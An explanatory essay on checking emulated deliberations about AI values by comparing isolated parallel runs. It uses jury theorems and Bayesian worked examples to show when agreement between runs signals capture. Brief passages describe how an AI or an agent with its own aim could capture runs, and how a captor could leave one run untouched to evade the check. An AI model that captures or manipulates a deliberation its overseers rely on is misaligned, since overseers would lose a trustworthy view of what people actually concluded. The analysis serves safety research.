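# Running independent parallel deliberations to detect drift and capture

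## The proposal and the worry it answers

Running independent parallel deliberations is a proposed safeguard for plans in which simulated people decide what a powerful AI should value. In such a plan, one or more people simulated on a computer think the question through, perhaps for thousands of years as they experience it, in what is called an emulated deliberation. The AI then adopts whatever they conclude. Whoever receives the conclusion of a single deliberation has little basis for deciding whether to trust it. The safeguard is to start many deliberations from different conditions, stop them from communicating, and compare their conclusions. Its proposers hope that agreement would offer some reassurance and that disagreement would serve as a warning.

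Much of their writing about the proposal is in comments on blog posts. They were responding to a worry about one particular way of giving an AI its goals, which this section explains first.

### Handing the question to an emulated person

Nobody has managed to write human values down as a list that an AI could safely follow. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an attempt to do without such a list. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

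*Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the same approach, puts the idea in one line. Suppose a function U gives every possible world w a number for how good that world is by some person's lights. U probably has no simple description, and the person doesn't know the description even if there is one. But the person can still define it:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

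A powerful AI should then take the action that maximises the expected value of U. The definition is short because it leaves out what counts as an idealised process, which is the hard part.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) filled that part in with *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His construction has two mathematical ingredients, H and T. H describes a particular human brain. According to *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, researchers would collect very detailed data about a real person and then define the virtual person as the simplest system that would match the data. T describes an idealised computer of unlimited power, which the virtual person can program from the inside. With T, the person can make a comfortable place to live, copy themself, build a community, simulate whole worlds, and take as long as they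 like. Eventually they output a number, or a definition of one, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. This gives the people inside a good deal of control. For example, they could arrange for the AI to score well by replacing itself with a better-designed agent.

The AI wouldn't have to run this process, only reason about what it would conclude, much as someone can be confident that a wise friend would condemn torture without hearing the friend's argument. Some readers doubted that an AI starting with modest hardware could work out even that simple a verdict from a brain scan. Christiano did not think the scheme adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. Part of its attraction was that people building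 AI under threat of catastrophe could concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

That person would lead a strange life, though. One reader asked what would happen if a kidnapper put you in a box and told you to spend the rest of your life on an obvious moral question. After ten years you might well give the wrong answer, out of mental illness or spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would let the person build pleasant surroundings and find company. This would ease the loneliness but create other problems. Early choices in designing a world shape later ones, so the final conclusion could depend on the order and accidents of what happened along the way, which is called path dependence. The person would also be strongly tempted to enjoy themselves and never get round to the question. And the first person would have to organise a whole society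 while keeping their own values steady, which one critic thought far too hard for anyone.

Christiano conceded that values might shift in less obvious ways too. Someone who woke up beside an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

### Ten thousand years in a house without internet

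The general form of this worry comes from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Would I think for ten thousand years?*. Armstrong distinguished thinking that solves a specific problem from thinking that changes your own values. He was responding to people who said that designing a safe AI takes a lot of thinking anyway, so it must be fine to delegate that thinking to a copy of oneself. If you instruct an AI to do whatever a copy of you would do after ten thousand years of reflection on morality, the copy's values are likely to drift. It seems much safer to give ten copies of yourself ten theorems to prove or disprove, with a subjective week for each. For cases in between, he suggested looking at how long the copies think, what kind of problem they have, and how much information they can send out.

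He also had a comparison that I suspect did more work than the argument.

A plan to make AI safe by locking its researchers in a house without internet for ten years, then acting on whatever they came up with, would have obvious flaws. The house would cut them off from rival approaches, different institutional cultures, and a surrounding society that tells them when they have gone astray. Armstrong observed that people are more willing to accept the same plan when it involves a simulation. He thought a simulation would probably be worse than the house, since whoever runs it could also manipulate the inhabitants' emotions and tiredness.

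Wei Dai replied beneath the post. The introduction to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes him as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and for long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. He asked why anyone needs to solve this problem now, since the emulated people could spend their first few years working out how to protect themselves against drift and the remaining thousands on the main question. He was more concerned that a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad, so he saw getting the social dynamics of an initial group right as the urgent task.

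Armstrong wasn't persuaded. He had already found problems in such schemes that other people had not expected, and he thought such a simulation would have failed if one of those people had gone into it at the time. He expected to fail if he tried to preserve his own values with only the resources inside the simulation, though he allowed that a group might do better. Dai accepted that some decisions can't wait for the emulated people. Someone outside has to choose who joins the group, how the members interact, how they settle on one answer if they disagree, and when they may change the rules. A bad choice could damage the group before its members had time to fix the problem.

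Dai's reply works reasonably well against slow drift that the group would notice. It works much less well against drift in the first few years, or in the standards by which the group would notice anything. Holding values fixed is not enough either. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. If that is right, emulated people with such technology could stop drift entirely, but they would also stop moral learning, which was the reason for letting them think so long. One commenter under Armstrong's post feared that values would become fixed in the wrong position, as they do in people who form their opinions in youth and never revise them.

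### Drift, capture and an honest change of mind

So the emulated people should be free to change their minds, but only in the right way. Two wrong ways matter here.

Drift is change in values or beliefs that comes from chance, copying or circumstance rather than from reasons the original people would accept. For example, a community of emulated scholars might start out caring about both happiness and fairness, but the teachers who care most about fairness happen to be dull lecturers. Students imitate the livelier teachers, later students imitate those students, and three centuries later nobody mentions fairness, even though nobody ever argued against it.

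Capture happens when a person or outside agent with their own aim, or an argument that persuades people whatever its merits, controls a deliberation's conclusion. For example, one of the scholars might want the AI to serve him and his copies. He could find a form of words that his colleagues can't resist and use it on them one at a time until they vote his way.

A third community starts out assuming that fish feel nothing, then learns that fish suffer and begins to count that suffering. Its values in practice have changed as much as in the other two cases, but if you went back and showed the original members the evidence, they would accept it as a reason for the change. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, makes a similar distinction when it discusses what we would decide if we could consider more arguments, "so long as the arguments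 weren't hacking my brain". The condition is clearly needed, but it comes with no procedure for telling which arguments would do that.

It helps a little to separate a change in beliefs from a change in how someone gets from beliefs to values. The community that learned about fish changed its values because its beliefs changed. The distinction doesn't settle every case, since chance can corrupt beliefs too, and a good philosophical argument might properly change how someone gets from beliefs to values. Christiano's person who discovers that they are hypothetical is a hard case, because they have learned something true about their situation but may draw a lesson from it that the real person would refuse to have an AI act on.

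Comparing deliberations is necessary only because there is no reliable way to inspect a long chain of reasoning and certify that every step was honest.

### From one deliberation to many

The suggestion that gives the check its simplest form came from another commenter under Armstrong's post, who began by asking what the alternative was. Either you do what you would have done after thinking for N years, or you commit yourself after thinking for less. The first risks drift. The second risks acting on too little thought, which isn't obviously better. The commenter then proposed some ways to improve the first option, and one of them goes like this:

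1. Make some number of copies of yourself, with slightly randomised starting conditions.
2. Let them think for a range of times, perhaps from one week to 10,000 years.
3. Before you see any of their answers, find out how far the answers converged.
4. If they converged strongly, worry less about the answer.

A run is one complete deliberation, from its starting conditions to its reported conclusion. The seed is the set of starting conditions that differ between runs: people, mood, order of topics, random events. Isolation means that runs exchange nothing while they deliberate. Convergence means that separate runs reach the same conclusion on the same question, and divergence means that they reach different ones.

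The spread of durations may be the cleverest part of the proposal, because it can show roughly when something started to go wrong. If the copies that thought for a week and those that thought for a century agree, but the copies that thought for 10,000 years disagree widely among themselves, you might settle for the century-long deliberation. The order of events in step three also matters, because someone who has read an attractive answer will be inclined to find agreement with it everywhere. If one of the answers is dangerously persuasive, it is better to know that it is an outlier before reading it.

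The same commenter also suggested restricting what the copies may think about. The commenter worried more about a copy who had lived a general sort of life for 10,000 years than about one who had spent the time on a single problem, unless that problem was metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. In that case the commenter probably wanted "some kind of value drift". In the terms used here, that means well-reasoned changes of mind rather than drift, and the example shows how easily people confuse the two.

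A participant in a separate discussion arrived at the parallel check by reasoning from engineering: if a process could go wrong, run several in parallel. An AI might lose values while extrapolating them, so he suggested keeping another AI as a reference, which makes two the minimum. He also thought that reflective equilibrium, a state in which general principles and particular judgements no longer conflict, is much more meaningful when a group reaches it than when a single mind does, at least if there is variation within the group.

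His opponent objected that groups can also converge in bad ways, and that whatever makes agreement among humans informative, such as productive discussion or the number of options they have considered, may be missing from a group of AIs. Until someone identifies which features make agreement informative, he argued, there is no reason to expect them to carry over. This objection seems right but incomplete. The original argument also confuses a group whose members talk to each other with several processes running in parallel. Discussion can correct a member's mistake or spread it to others, and running the processes in isolation prevents both.

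### Counting the answers before reading them

Dai proposed a far more ambitious version in 2026. He imagined a person or civilisation that isn't very competent at philosophy (he included himself) but has gained an enormous amount of computing power, perhaps through an AI that faithfully tries to do what its users want. The AI isn't much good at philosophy either, or its users can't rule out that it could talk them into anything with clever arguments. Dai asked how they could use the computing power to make philosophical progress.

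His answer was to simulate a diverse range of civilisations, so that they don't all fall into the same cognitive traps, and to study the distribution of their conclusions. The whole unfiltered output goes into a secure database, and nobody reads it. Relatively simple and secure algorithms then measure what percentage of the civilisations think they have solved ethics, decision theory or metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how to make progress in it). They also count the clusters of solutions to each problem and check whether particular types of intelligence or civilisation tend towards particular conclusions. The users use these statistics to decide which clusters look more promising or safer to examine. They then work out what precautions to take before looking at an actual argument, perhaps with ideas from the simulations themselves. They need this caution because some of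 the arguments might harm whoever reads them, and an advanced AI sent in to read them first might be vulnerable too.

An early objection was that hardly anyone would be in this position. A civilisation would have to distrust its own philosophy, be able to amass the computing power, and be coordinated enough that no member used that power to build an AI ruler first, yet still be bad at philosophy. Dai thought even very competent civilisations might want the check, since it is hard to be certain enough of one's own competence to go without it. Thousands or even millions of simulations would use very little compared with the resources of a universe, which a philosophical mistake could waste.

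Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised a deeper objection. He filled in the scenario with an AI that says only minimising suffering matters. When questioned, it reveals that by "suffering" it basically means training loss, the error score that developers reduce when they train a model, and that its case rests on simplicity and intuition. The user stops asking for fear that the AI will be far too persuasive. Kokotajlo pointed out that the classic remedy is to ask the AI to predict what you would conclude if you were a bit smarter and had more time, and to explain how and why that conclusion would change with the initial conditions. He took Dai to be proposing instead that the AI search thousands of civilisations for reasoning that might appeal to the user, and present it in a big list. He argued that if you can trust the AI to pick out good reasoning, you should be able to trust it to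 do the reasoning, and could simply ask it for ten thousand years of philosophy in styles you would recognise as valid.

Dai gave two answers. First, he might be too corrupted or biased to serve as a starting point. Many people, and perhaps whole societies, might fare badly if an AI extrapolated their views in this way, so he shouldn't assume he would be an exception. Second, he wanted the statistics rather than a list, and he wanted them from algorithms too simple to have a philosophical agenda. He didn't see how to get anything similar by asking his AI to do philosophy.

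The second answer meets the objection for the early stages. Counting how many civilisations claim to have solved ethics takes no philosophical judgement. Sorting their solutions into clusters takes more, because two civilisations may express one theory in different vocabularies, or use the same words for different theories, and a simple program could easily miss this. By the end, somebody has to read an argument and decide whether it is any good. Kokotajlo's question therefore still applies, though there are far fewer arguments to judge and the reader has some idea of how common each one is.

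### The choices that decide what a comparison is worth

Nobody can yet emulate a person, so nobody has run this check with emulated people, and all the evidence about it is indirect. That evidence comes from probability theory, philosophical argument, and other things that people have run in parallel or found already separated, including computer programs, groups of volunteers, isolated communities and language models. How well it applies to this check depends on four choices that the proposals make differently or leave open.

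The first is what differs between the seeds. Slightly randomised copies of one person differ in mood and luck but share that person's blind spots, so their agreement may reflect the person more than the question. Dai's civilisations differ in nearly everything, so their agreement would be more convincing, but their disagreement would be harder to explain, since they may have had different values from the start and never drifted.

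Blocking messages between simulations is presumably easy, but it is harder to keep out anything with access to all of them, such as an AI that builds every run and could influence the people inside. Those people may also respond to their audience. In a related discussion, a defender of simulating whole civilisations argued that philosophers who wake up in an obviously artificial setting know they are working for someone else, whom they may try to deceive, whereas the inhabitants of an apparently natural planet want to solve philosophy for themselves. The defender would stop each simulation before its inhabitants built AI, but the other party doubted that the simulators could always tell when that was about to happen.

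It is not obvious what to compare across the runs. Christiano's emulated person outputs a number or a definition of one, and two very different definitions could direct an AI to do the same things. The runs might also agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons, or agree on the reasons but disagree about one fact. The commenter who proposed randomised copies asked only for the degree of convergence. Dai also wanted to know which features of a civilisation went with which conclusions, which could help to explain a disagreement as well as detect it.

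The last question is who should compare the results. A human judge can recognise the same idea in different words, but only by reading the arguments, and one of those may capture the judge. An advanced AI can read far more, but it may be open to the same arguments or have its own views about which answer should win. A simple program is probably the hardest of the three to persuade, but it is also the most likely to mistake two wordings of one theory for two different theories.

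## The probability of agreement among runs that share a source

If every run reaches the same conclusion, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the runs would have agreed anyway, whether right or wrong. Mathematicians first studied this kind of problem for juries.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote, where exactly one option is correct. It needs two assumptions:

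- Competence: every voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: knowing whether one voter is right tells you nothing about whether any other voter is.

If both hold, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero.

If each voter is independently right with probability p = 0.7, three voters are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that this rises to 93.8% for fourteen voters, with ties broken by a coin toss. By their formula, ten independent voters who all agree are right with probability 1/(1 + (0.3/0.7)¹⁰), or about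 99.98%. The theorem also implies that if p is below 1/2, a large enough group is almost always wrong, as Aksu (2026) explains in *Odds Law*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), every jury theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group decides. Under indirect normativity, if the AI's goal is whatever a run concludes, no run can be wrong, and two runs that disagree define two different goals. Applying a jury theorem therefore requires a standard outside the runs, such as what the starting people would conclude if they reasoned without drift or capture. Below, a run is "right" if its conclusion matches that standard.

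### Why isolated runs still share errors

Isolating runs stops them from affecting each other, but it doesn't make them probabilistically independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. If they were, agreement among ten mediocre runs would be strong evidence that their answer was right. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes causal from probabilistic independence. In one of its examples, jurors never speak to each other, but sunny weather makes each of them see more good in the defendant. If the first juror thinks the defendant is innocent, it is more likely that the day is sunny, and so the second juror is more likely to think the defendant is innocent too.

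Common causes of this sort are widespread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared language, concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat. Slightly randomised copies of one person share nearly all of these, along with the software that simulates them. If one copy goes wrong, the most likely reason may be something the other copies share.

One repair is to hold common causes such as the weather and the evidence fixed, which makes jurors who don't communicate independent again. But then we can't assume that each juror is probably right, because in some circumstances every juror is probably wrong, for example when a witness is lying and seems honest. Dietrich and Spiekermann have a version of the theorem that allows for this, provided that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more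 likely to reach a correct majority, but their chance of doing so levels off below 1, at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

### The effective number of runs

A simple formula shows how much information the shared causes destroy. Score each run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If every pair of runs has correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the runs are always right or wrong together, the variance of the average is larger:

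(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Now ask how many independent runs would give an equally precise average. The answer is the effective number of runs:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, ten runs carry as much information as about 5.3 independent runs, 100 runs as much as 9.2, and 1,000 runs as much as 9.9. The last 900 runs together add less information than one independent run would. The equivalent number of independent runs can't exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, however many runs are added.

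*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the inflation factor to papers by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992) on correlated votes. Ladha found that Condorcet's conclusion for very large groups still holds if the average correlation is low enough. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied numerical estimates with correlated errors and found that the upper bounds on their combined precision tend to be remarkably low. Language-model judges can also be correlated in practice. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put the effective number of ten such judges at about 3.5.

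The effective number describes how precise an average is, but people often misread it as describing how reliable a majority is. Suppose each run is right with probability 0.9 on half of all questions and 0.6 on the harder half. Overall, the runs have a correlation of 0.12, which caps the effective number at about 8. Yet a majority of 1,000 runs would almost never be wrong, because each run is more likely to be right than wrong on both kinds of question. According to Aksu, adding voters does not eliminate the risk of a wrong majority if and only if shared causes can push the voters below chance. Sasahara and colleagues construct three positively correlated advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than if they were independent.

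So r alone is a poor guide to whether agreement is safe. It matters more whether anything could make most of the runs wrong at once.

### Ten runs that all agree

Suppose ten runs answer a question that has two possible answers. With probability 0.05, a shared influence leads every run to the wrong answer. Otherwise, each run is independently right with probability p = 0.7. All ten runs give the same answer.

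This could have happened in three ways:

1. The influence was present: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.
2. It was absent and all ten runs were right: 0.95 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.0268.
3. It was absent and all ten runs were wrong: 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006.

The total probability that all ten runs agree is about 0.0768. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the influence was present is 0.05/0.0768, or about 65%, so the unanimous answer has only a 35% chance of being right. A single run picked at random, with nothing known about the others, would be right 66.5% of the time, so in this case learning that all ten runs agree makes the answer less likely to be right.

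When p = 0.7, ten honest runs are all right only about once in 35 attempts. The influence is rare, but more common than that, so unanimous agreement suggests influence. When p = 0.95, ten honest runs agree about 60% of the time, and their agreement needs no special explanation.

| Unanimous runs | Influence present (p = 0.7) | Answer right (p = 0.7) | Influence present (p = 0.95) | Answer right (p = 0.95) |
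|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 81% | 6% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 75% | 6% | 94% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 8% | 92% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% | 13% | 87% |

Unanimity is therefore reassuring only on questions where honest runs would usually agree. The commenter who proposed randomised copies suggested worrying less about an answer if the copies converged strongly. That is good advice for the right-hand columns of the table but not for most of the left-hand ones. Adding runs can make unanimity less reassuring, because each run lowers the chance that honest runs would all agree but does not change the chance of a shared influence. If the influence is rarer, it takes more unanimous runs before it becomes likely. For example, if its prior probability is one in a thousand and p = 0.7, its probability is about 3% after ten unanimous runs and about 56% after twenty.

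Majorities are still useful. Someone who decides in advance to follow the majority of a large number of these runs will be right about 95% of the time, because the influence is usually absent. When it is absent, around 30% of the runs will disagree with the majority. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that fourteen independent advisers with p = 0.7 split, with at least two on each side, about 95% of the time. A healthy set of runs normally splits like this on a moderately hard question.

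The correlation between runs in this example is again about 0.10, so the effective number would correctly show that a thousand runs are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A reader couldn't tell from that number that the unanimous cases are the ones to distrust.

### Unanimous witnesses and unanimous judges

In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues applied this reasoning to several systems with a hidden failure state, a rare condition that changes what every measurement is likely to show.

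Gunn and colleagues' most striking case is the police line-up. They took their error rates from an experiment in which 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the perpetrator when he or she was present, and 80% picked someone when the perpetrator was absent. They assumed that the witnesses who picked someone when the perpetrator was absent chose at random among six people, which gives each witness a 13.3% chance of picking an innocent suspect. They also assumed that a small fraction of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or the police drop hints, and that each witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not the suspect is guilty. They set the prior probability of guilt at 50%.

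If 1% of line-ups are biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

A biased line-up is a milder failure than the influence in the worked example. It leads witnesses to pick the suspect whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so as the number of unanimous witnesses grows, confidence sinks back towards the 50% it started from. The influence in the worked example always favours the wrong answer, so confidence sinks towards zero. A blind spot that all the runs share might behave like the biased line-up and produce the right answer by luck some of the time. Capture by someone whose aims conflict with the starting people's values would be closer to the worked example.

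Gunn and colleagues also found a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn. In their model, each judge condemns a guilty defendant with probability 0.75, an innocent one with probability 0.14, and any defendant with probability 0.95 if the proceedings are biased. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is 59% when all 23 judges condemn and 79% when 22 do. The judges talked to each other, so the model can't be exact, but requiring at least one dissenter makes more sense than it first appears.

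Gunn and colleagues give another example that is closer to emulated people. Cryptographic programs often check whether a number is prime with a randomised test that catches a non-prime at least three times in four. After 64 repetitions, the chance of missing one should be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error could flip a single bit in the program and make it accept every number. They estimated the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Repeating the test on the same faulty machine doesn't reduce that chance, and runs on shared software would have the same weakness.

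People don't seem to reason well by instinct when too much evidence in one direction could mislead them. *Too Good to Be True* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions in such a setting. They did poorly overall, and groups did about as well as individuals.

### Influence that reaches only some runs

The worked example makes an important and unrealistic assumption that the influence, when present, determines the answer in every run. A single dissenting run therefore proves that the influence was absent. In the example, if nine of the ten runs agree and one doesn't, the majority is right with probability 99.9%.

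Suppose instead that the influence, when present, takes over each run with probability 0.9 and leaves the rest to reason honestly with p = 0.7. If all ten runs agree, the probability that the influence is present is about 47%. If they split nine to one, it is about 14%, and the majority answer is right about 86% of the time. A dissenter is still reassuring, but much less so. A captor who understood the calculation might also leave one run alone on purpose.

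An influence can make the majority wrong without producing suspiciously high agreement. Suppose it controls four of ten runs, and the other six are honest, each correct with probability p = 0.7. The wrong answer then wins an outright majority about 58% of the time, usually in a vote that looks like ordinary disagreement. Hossain and colleagues found a related problem in panels of language models. When errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation across the panel could fall even as its majority became less reliable. Looking for near-unanimity or a high average correlation would miss such failures. Detecting them requires knowing which runs have something in common and comparing those groups with the rest.

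### Questions with many answers

Moral questions seldom have just two possible answers. This helps honest runs in one respect, because their mistakes can be spread over several wrong answers. Suppose there are seven answers, and each run picks the right one with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Each run is more likely to be wrong than right, but the right answer still gets the most votes on average. By a bound in Aksu, the answer with the most votes among 100 independent runs is right at least 93% of the time.

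The scattering also makes complete agreement less likely among honest runs. Ten honest runs of this kind all give the correct answer about once in 10,000 attempts, so unanimity would raise the chance of influence from the original 5% to more than 99%.

But runs may make the same mistake. If a tempting wrong answer attracts most of them, further runs only add to its lead. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* reports that this often happens in repeated samples from a single language model. Even if nobody plants the wrong answer, a sufficiently difficult question can have the same effect as a shared influence, much as difficult inputs can make independently written programs fail together.

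The value of p depends on what the comparison program counts as the same answer, as well as on the people who deliberate. If the program uses broad categories, honest runs will agree more often, but we will learn less about the details from their agreement. With narrow categories, honest runs will rarely agree, and any agreement will look suspicious.

### Estimating how often honest runs are right

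Everything so far has taken p as given, but in practice nobody would know it. The chance of the influence is 65% if p is 0.7 but only 8% if p is 0.95.

If p is equally likely beforehand to be 0.7 or 0.95, ten unanimous runs make the influence about 14% likely. This is much closer to the lower of the two results than to their average, because the agreement is itself evidence that the question was easy. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the probability is 22% after ten unanimous runs and 73% after a hundred. It still rises with the number of runs, but more slowly than when p is known to be 0.7. The result depends heavily on the range of values initially assumed for p. Gunn and colleagues had a similar difficulty with line-ups that might be biased to any degree, and used only two levels of bias because they lacked the data for more.

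The natural remedy is to test the runs on questions whose answers are already known. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each language-model judge's accuracy and to find mistakes that the judges share. In emulated deliberations, the outsiders could slip in questions whose answers they know and the people inside don't. The proportion of right answers estimates p, and the proportion of questions on which every run gives the same wrong answer estimates how often something misleads them all.

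A unanimous mistake on such a test would be strong evidence that the runs do not err independently. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that fourteen independent advisers, each correct with probability 0.7, should all be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. In their simulations of correlated advisers, this happened once in about 2,000 questions with weak correlation and once in about 66 with stronger correlation. A clean record is less informative, because an influence that affects one question in a hundred would escape a test of a hundred questions more than a third of the time, and one with an aim of its own might not affect the test questions at all.

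The test questions also have to be about as hard as the real one. Sasahara and colleagues compare a set of questions that all have p = 0.7 with a set in which half have p = 0.51 and half have p = 0.89. Average accuracy is the same, but a majority of fourteen independent advisers is right 94% of the time on the first set and only 76% of the time on the second. The accuracy of a large majority also depends on the subject. *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) compares the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine data sets. When dermatologists agreed almost completely about a skin lesion, they were nearly always right. When American football fans agreed completely about who would win a game, they were right about 70% of the time. Experts who agreed almost completely on which of two players would do better in fantasy football were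 right only about 60% of the time.

Lee and Lee could measure this because somebody eventually diagnosed the lesions and played the games. Moral questions are rarely settled later in this way. Those with an answer that nearly everyone accepts, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, are easy, so testing on them would give a value of p close to 1 and make agreement on harder questions look safer than it is. The hard ones are hard partly because informed people still disagree about them, so there is no accepted answer to score the runs against. Theorems and factual puzzles would expose some shared faults, such as a simulation bug that makes everyone careless, but skill at proving theorems may have little to do with skill at ethics.

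A historical test might get a little further. Researchers could start runs with emulated people who had grown up in a society that accepted slavery, and see how many came to reject it. The question would be difficult for those people, and most people today are confident of the answer. But the test would still measure the runs against present-day opinion, which may contain mistakes that a good deliberation ought to correct.

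## Whether divergence shows drift and convergence shows correctness

Without an answer key, the people outside have to judge the runs by how far apart their conclusions are. Extra conditions must hold before divergence shows drift or convergence shows correctness. Philosophers worked out most of those conditions while debating whether moral disagreement is evidence against there being any moral truth.

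### How a bad mood could decide a moral theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of indirect normativity called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act on the result. In 2008 Marcello, a commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays on ethics, saw no particular reason to expect the result to be coherent, because the arguments people come to trust might depend on accidents, such as their mood when they heard them.

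Suppose you first hear the case for animal rights after sleeping badly, from a speaker who irritates you. You dismiss it as sentimental. When you hear a similar argument about future generations, you already have a precedent for dismissing it, and after a few years you have a theory of why such feelings are unreliable. If you had slept well, you might have built a theory of why they deserve trust. Both theories might be free of logical errors. The small initial difference grows because you judge new arguments partly by the ones you already trust.

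If Marcello is right, slightly randomised copies of one person could end up far apart even if nothing goes wrong. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found something like this in a simple computer model. Each simulated agent sorts 32 imaginary cases, each a string of five yes-or-no features, into those it accepts and those it rejects. An agent's principle consists of one central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can move the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or put the case off until later.

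Ten agents do this independently, and the model guarantees that each ends with its principle and judgements in line. There are 128 possible non-trivial endpoints. When the agents started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different endpoints. When they all started with the same principle, they still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another point at which they could separate. They agreed well only when they also shared their habits for resolving conflicts, their ranking of the features, the number of their intuitions and the order in which they met the cases.

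Baumgaertner and Lassiter thought it very unlikely that real people would share all this. Copies of one emulated person could share most of it by construction. The copies would then agree easily, but their agreement might reflect similar histories of choices rather than anything about the question.

The model probably exaggerates how long the effects of accidents last, because an agent that has accepted or rejected a case can never reconsider it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule so that every agent would finish, but it also stops agents from backing out of an early wrong turn, which real people sometimes do. Still, the agents diverge even though each one applies the method correctly, so their divergence isn't drift in the ordinary sense.

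### Acting on what the runs share, or picking one at random

Yudkowsky answered Marcello that an AI should act where coherence exists and nowhere else. Elsewhere he added that if extrapolation has several possible endpoints, the AI should keep acceptable options open for all of them rather than choose between them itself. Applied to parallel runs, this means acting on the conclusions the runs share and leaving the rest undecided.

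It is hard to decide how much agreement to require. If nearly every run has to agree, a foolish minority gets a veto. One critic gave the example of a minority who believe that death is good for people and could prevent an AI from helping everyone else live longer. If a bare majority is enough, that majority could approve something terrible for the rest. Other critics doubted that there is much agreement to act on, in which case the AI would do almost nothing. Inaction would also harm people if, for example, the runs disagreed about whether to cure a disease.

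A commenter called orthonormal was less troubled by divergence. Orthonormal considered a scheme in which a thousand copies of Paul Christiano live together, comfortably and immortally, and discuss what an AI should do until a large supermajority favours some plan. Orthonormal agreed that the outcome would be chaotic, in that slightly different versions of the scheme could steer the AI towards very different futures, but would be fairly happy with a future drawn at random from all the honest versions. A question can have many acceptable answers even though some answers, such as filling the universe with paperclips, are bad.

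This seems right for draws from honest deliberations, and it means that divergence by itself needn't be alarming. But if someone has captured three runs out of ten, a random draw gives that person a 30% chance of deciding the future, so the people outside still have to tell the honest runs from the captured ones.

The random draw also suits some people better than others. People who are unsure of their values mostly stand to gain from a long reflection, even if its endpoint is partly arbitrary. But someone who is already certain, for example, that preventing suffering comes first could lose what they care about most to a process that might as easily have preserved it.

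### Several endpoints with an equal claim

The theory behind this is that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once held roughly this view as his best guess about the nature of ethics. After examining it, he came to think that it can't supply a single authoritative answer, at least without strong assumptions about how people would turn out once idealised.

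His argument starts from a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its code. You could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then look in the slot to check that its goal hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits that the idealisation is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. So there is nothing independent to check the output against.

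Carlsmith then imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist, you learn that it would convert you too, and you must decide whether your idealised self should read it. You may call the book brainwashing beforehand, but you would call it an insight afterwards. The order of experiences may also matter, since someone who read the novel after a year of charity work might react differently from someone who read it first.

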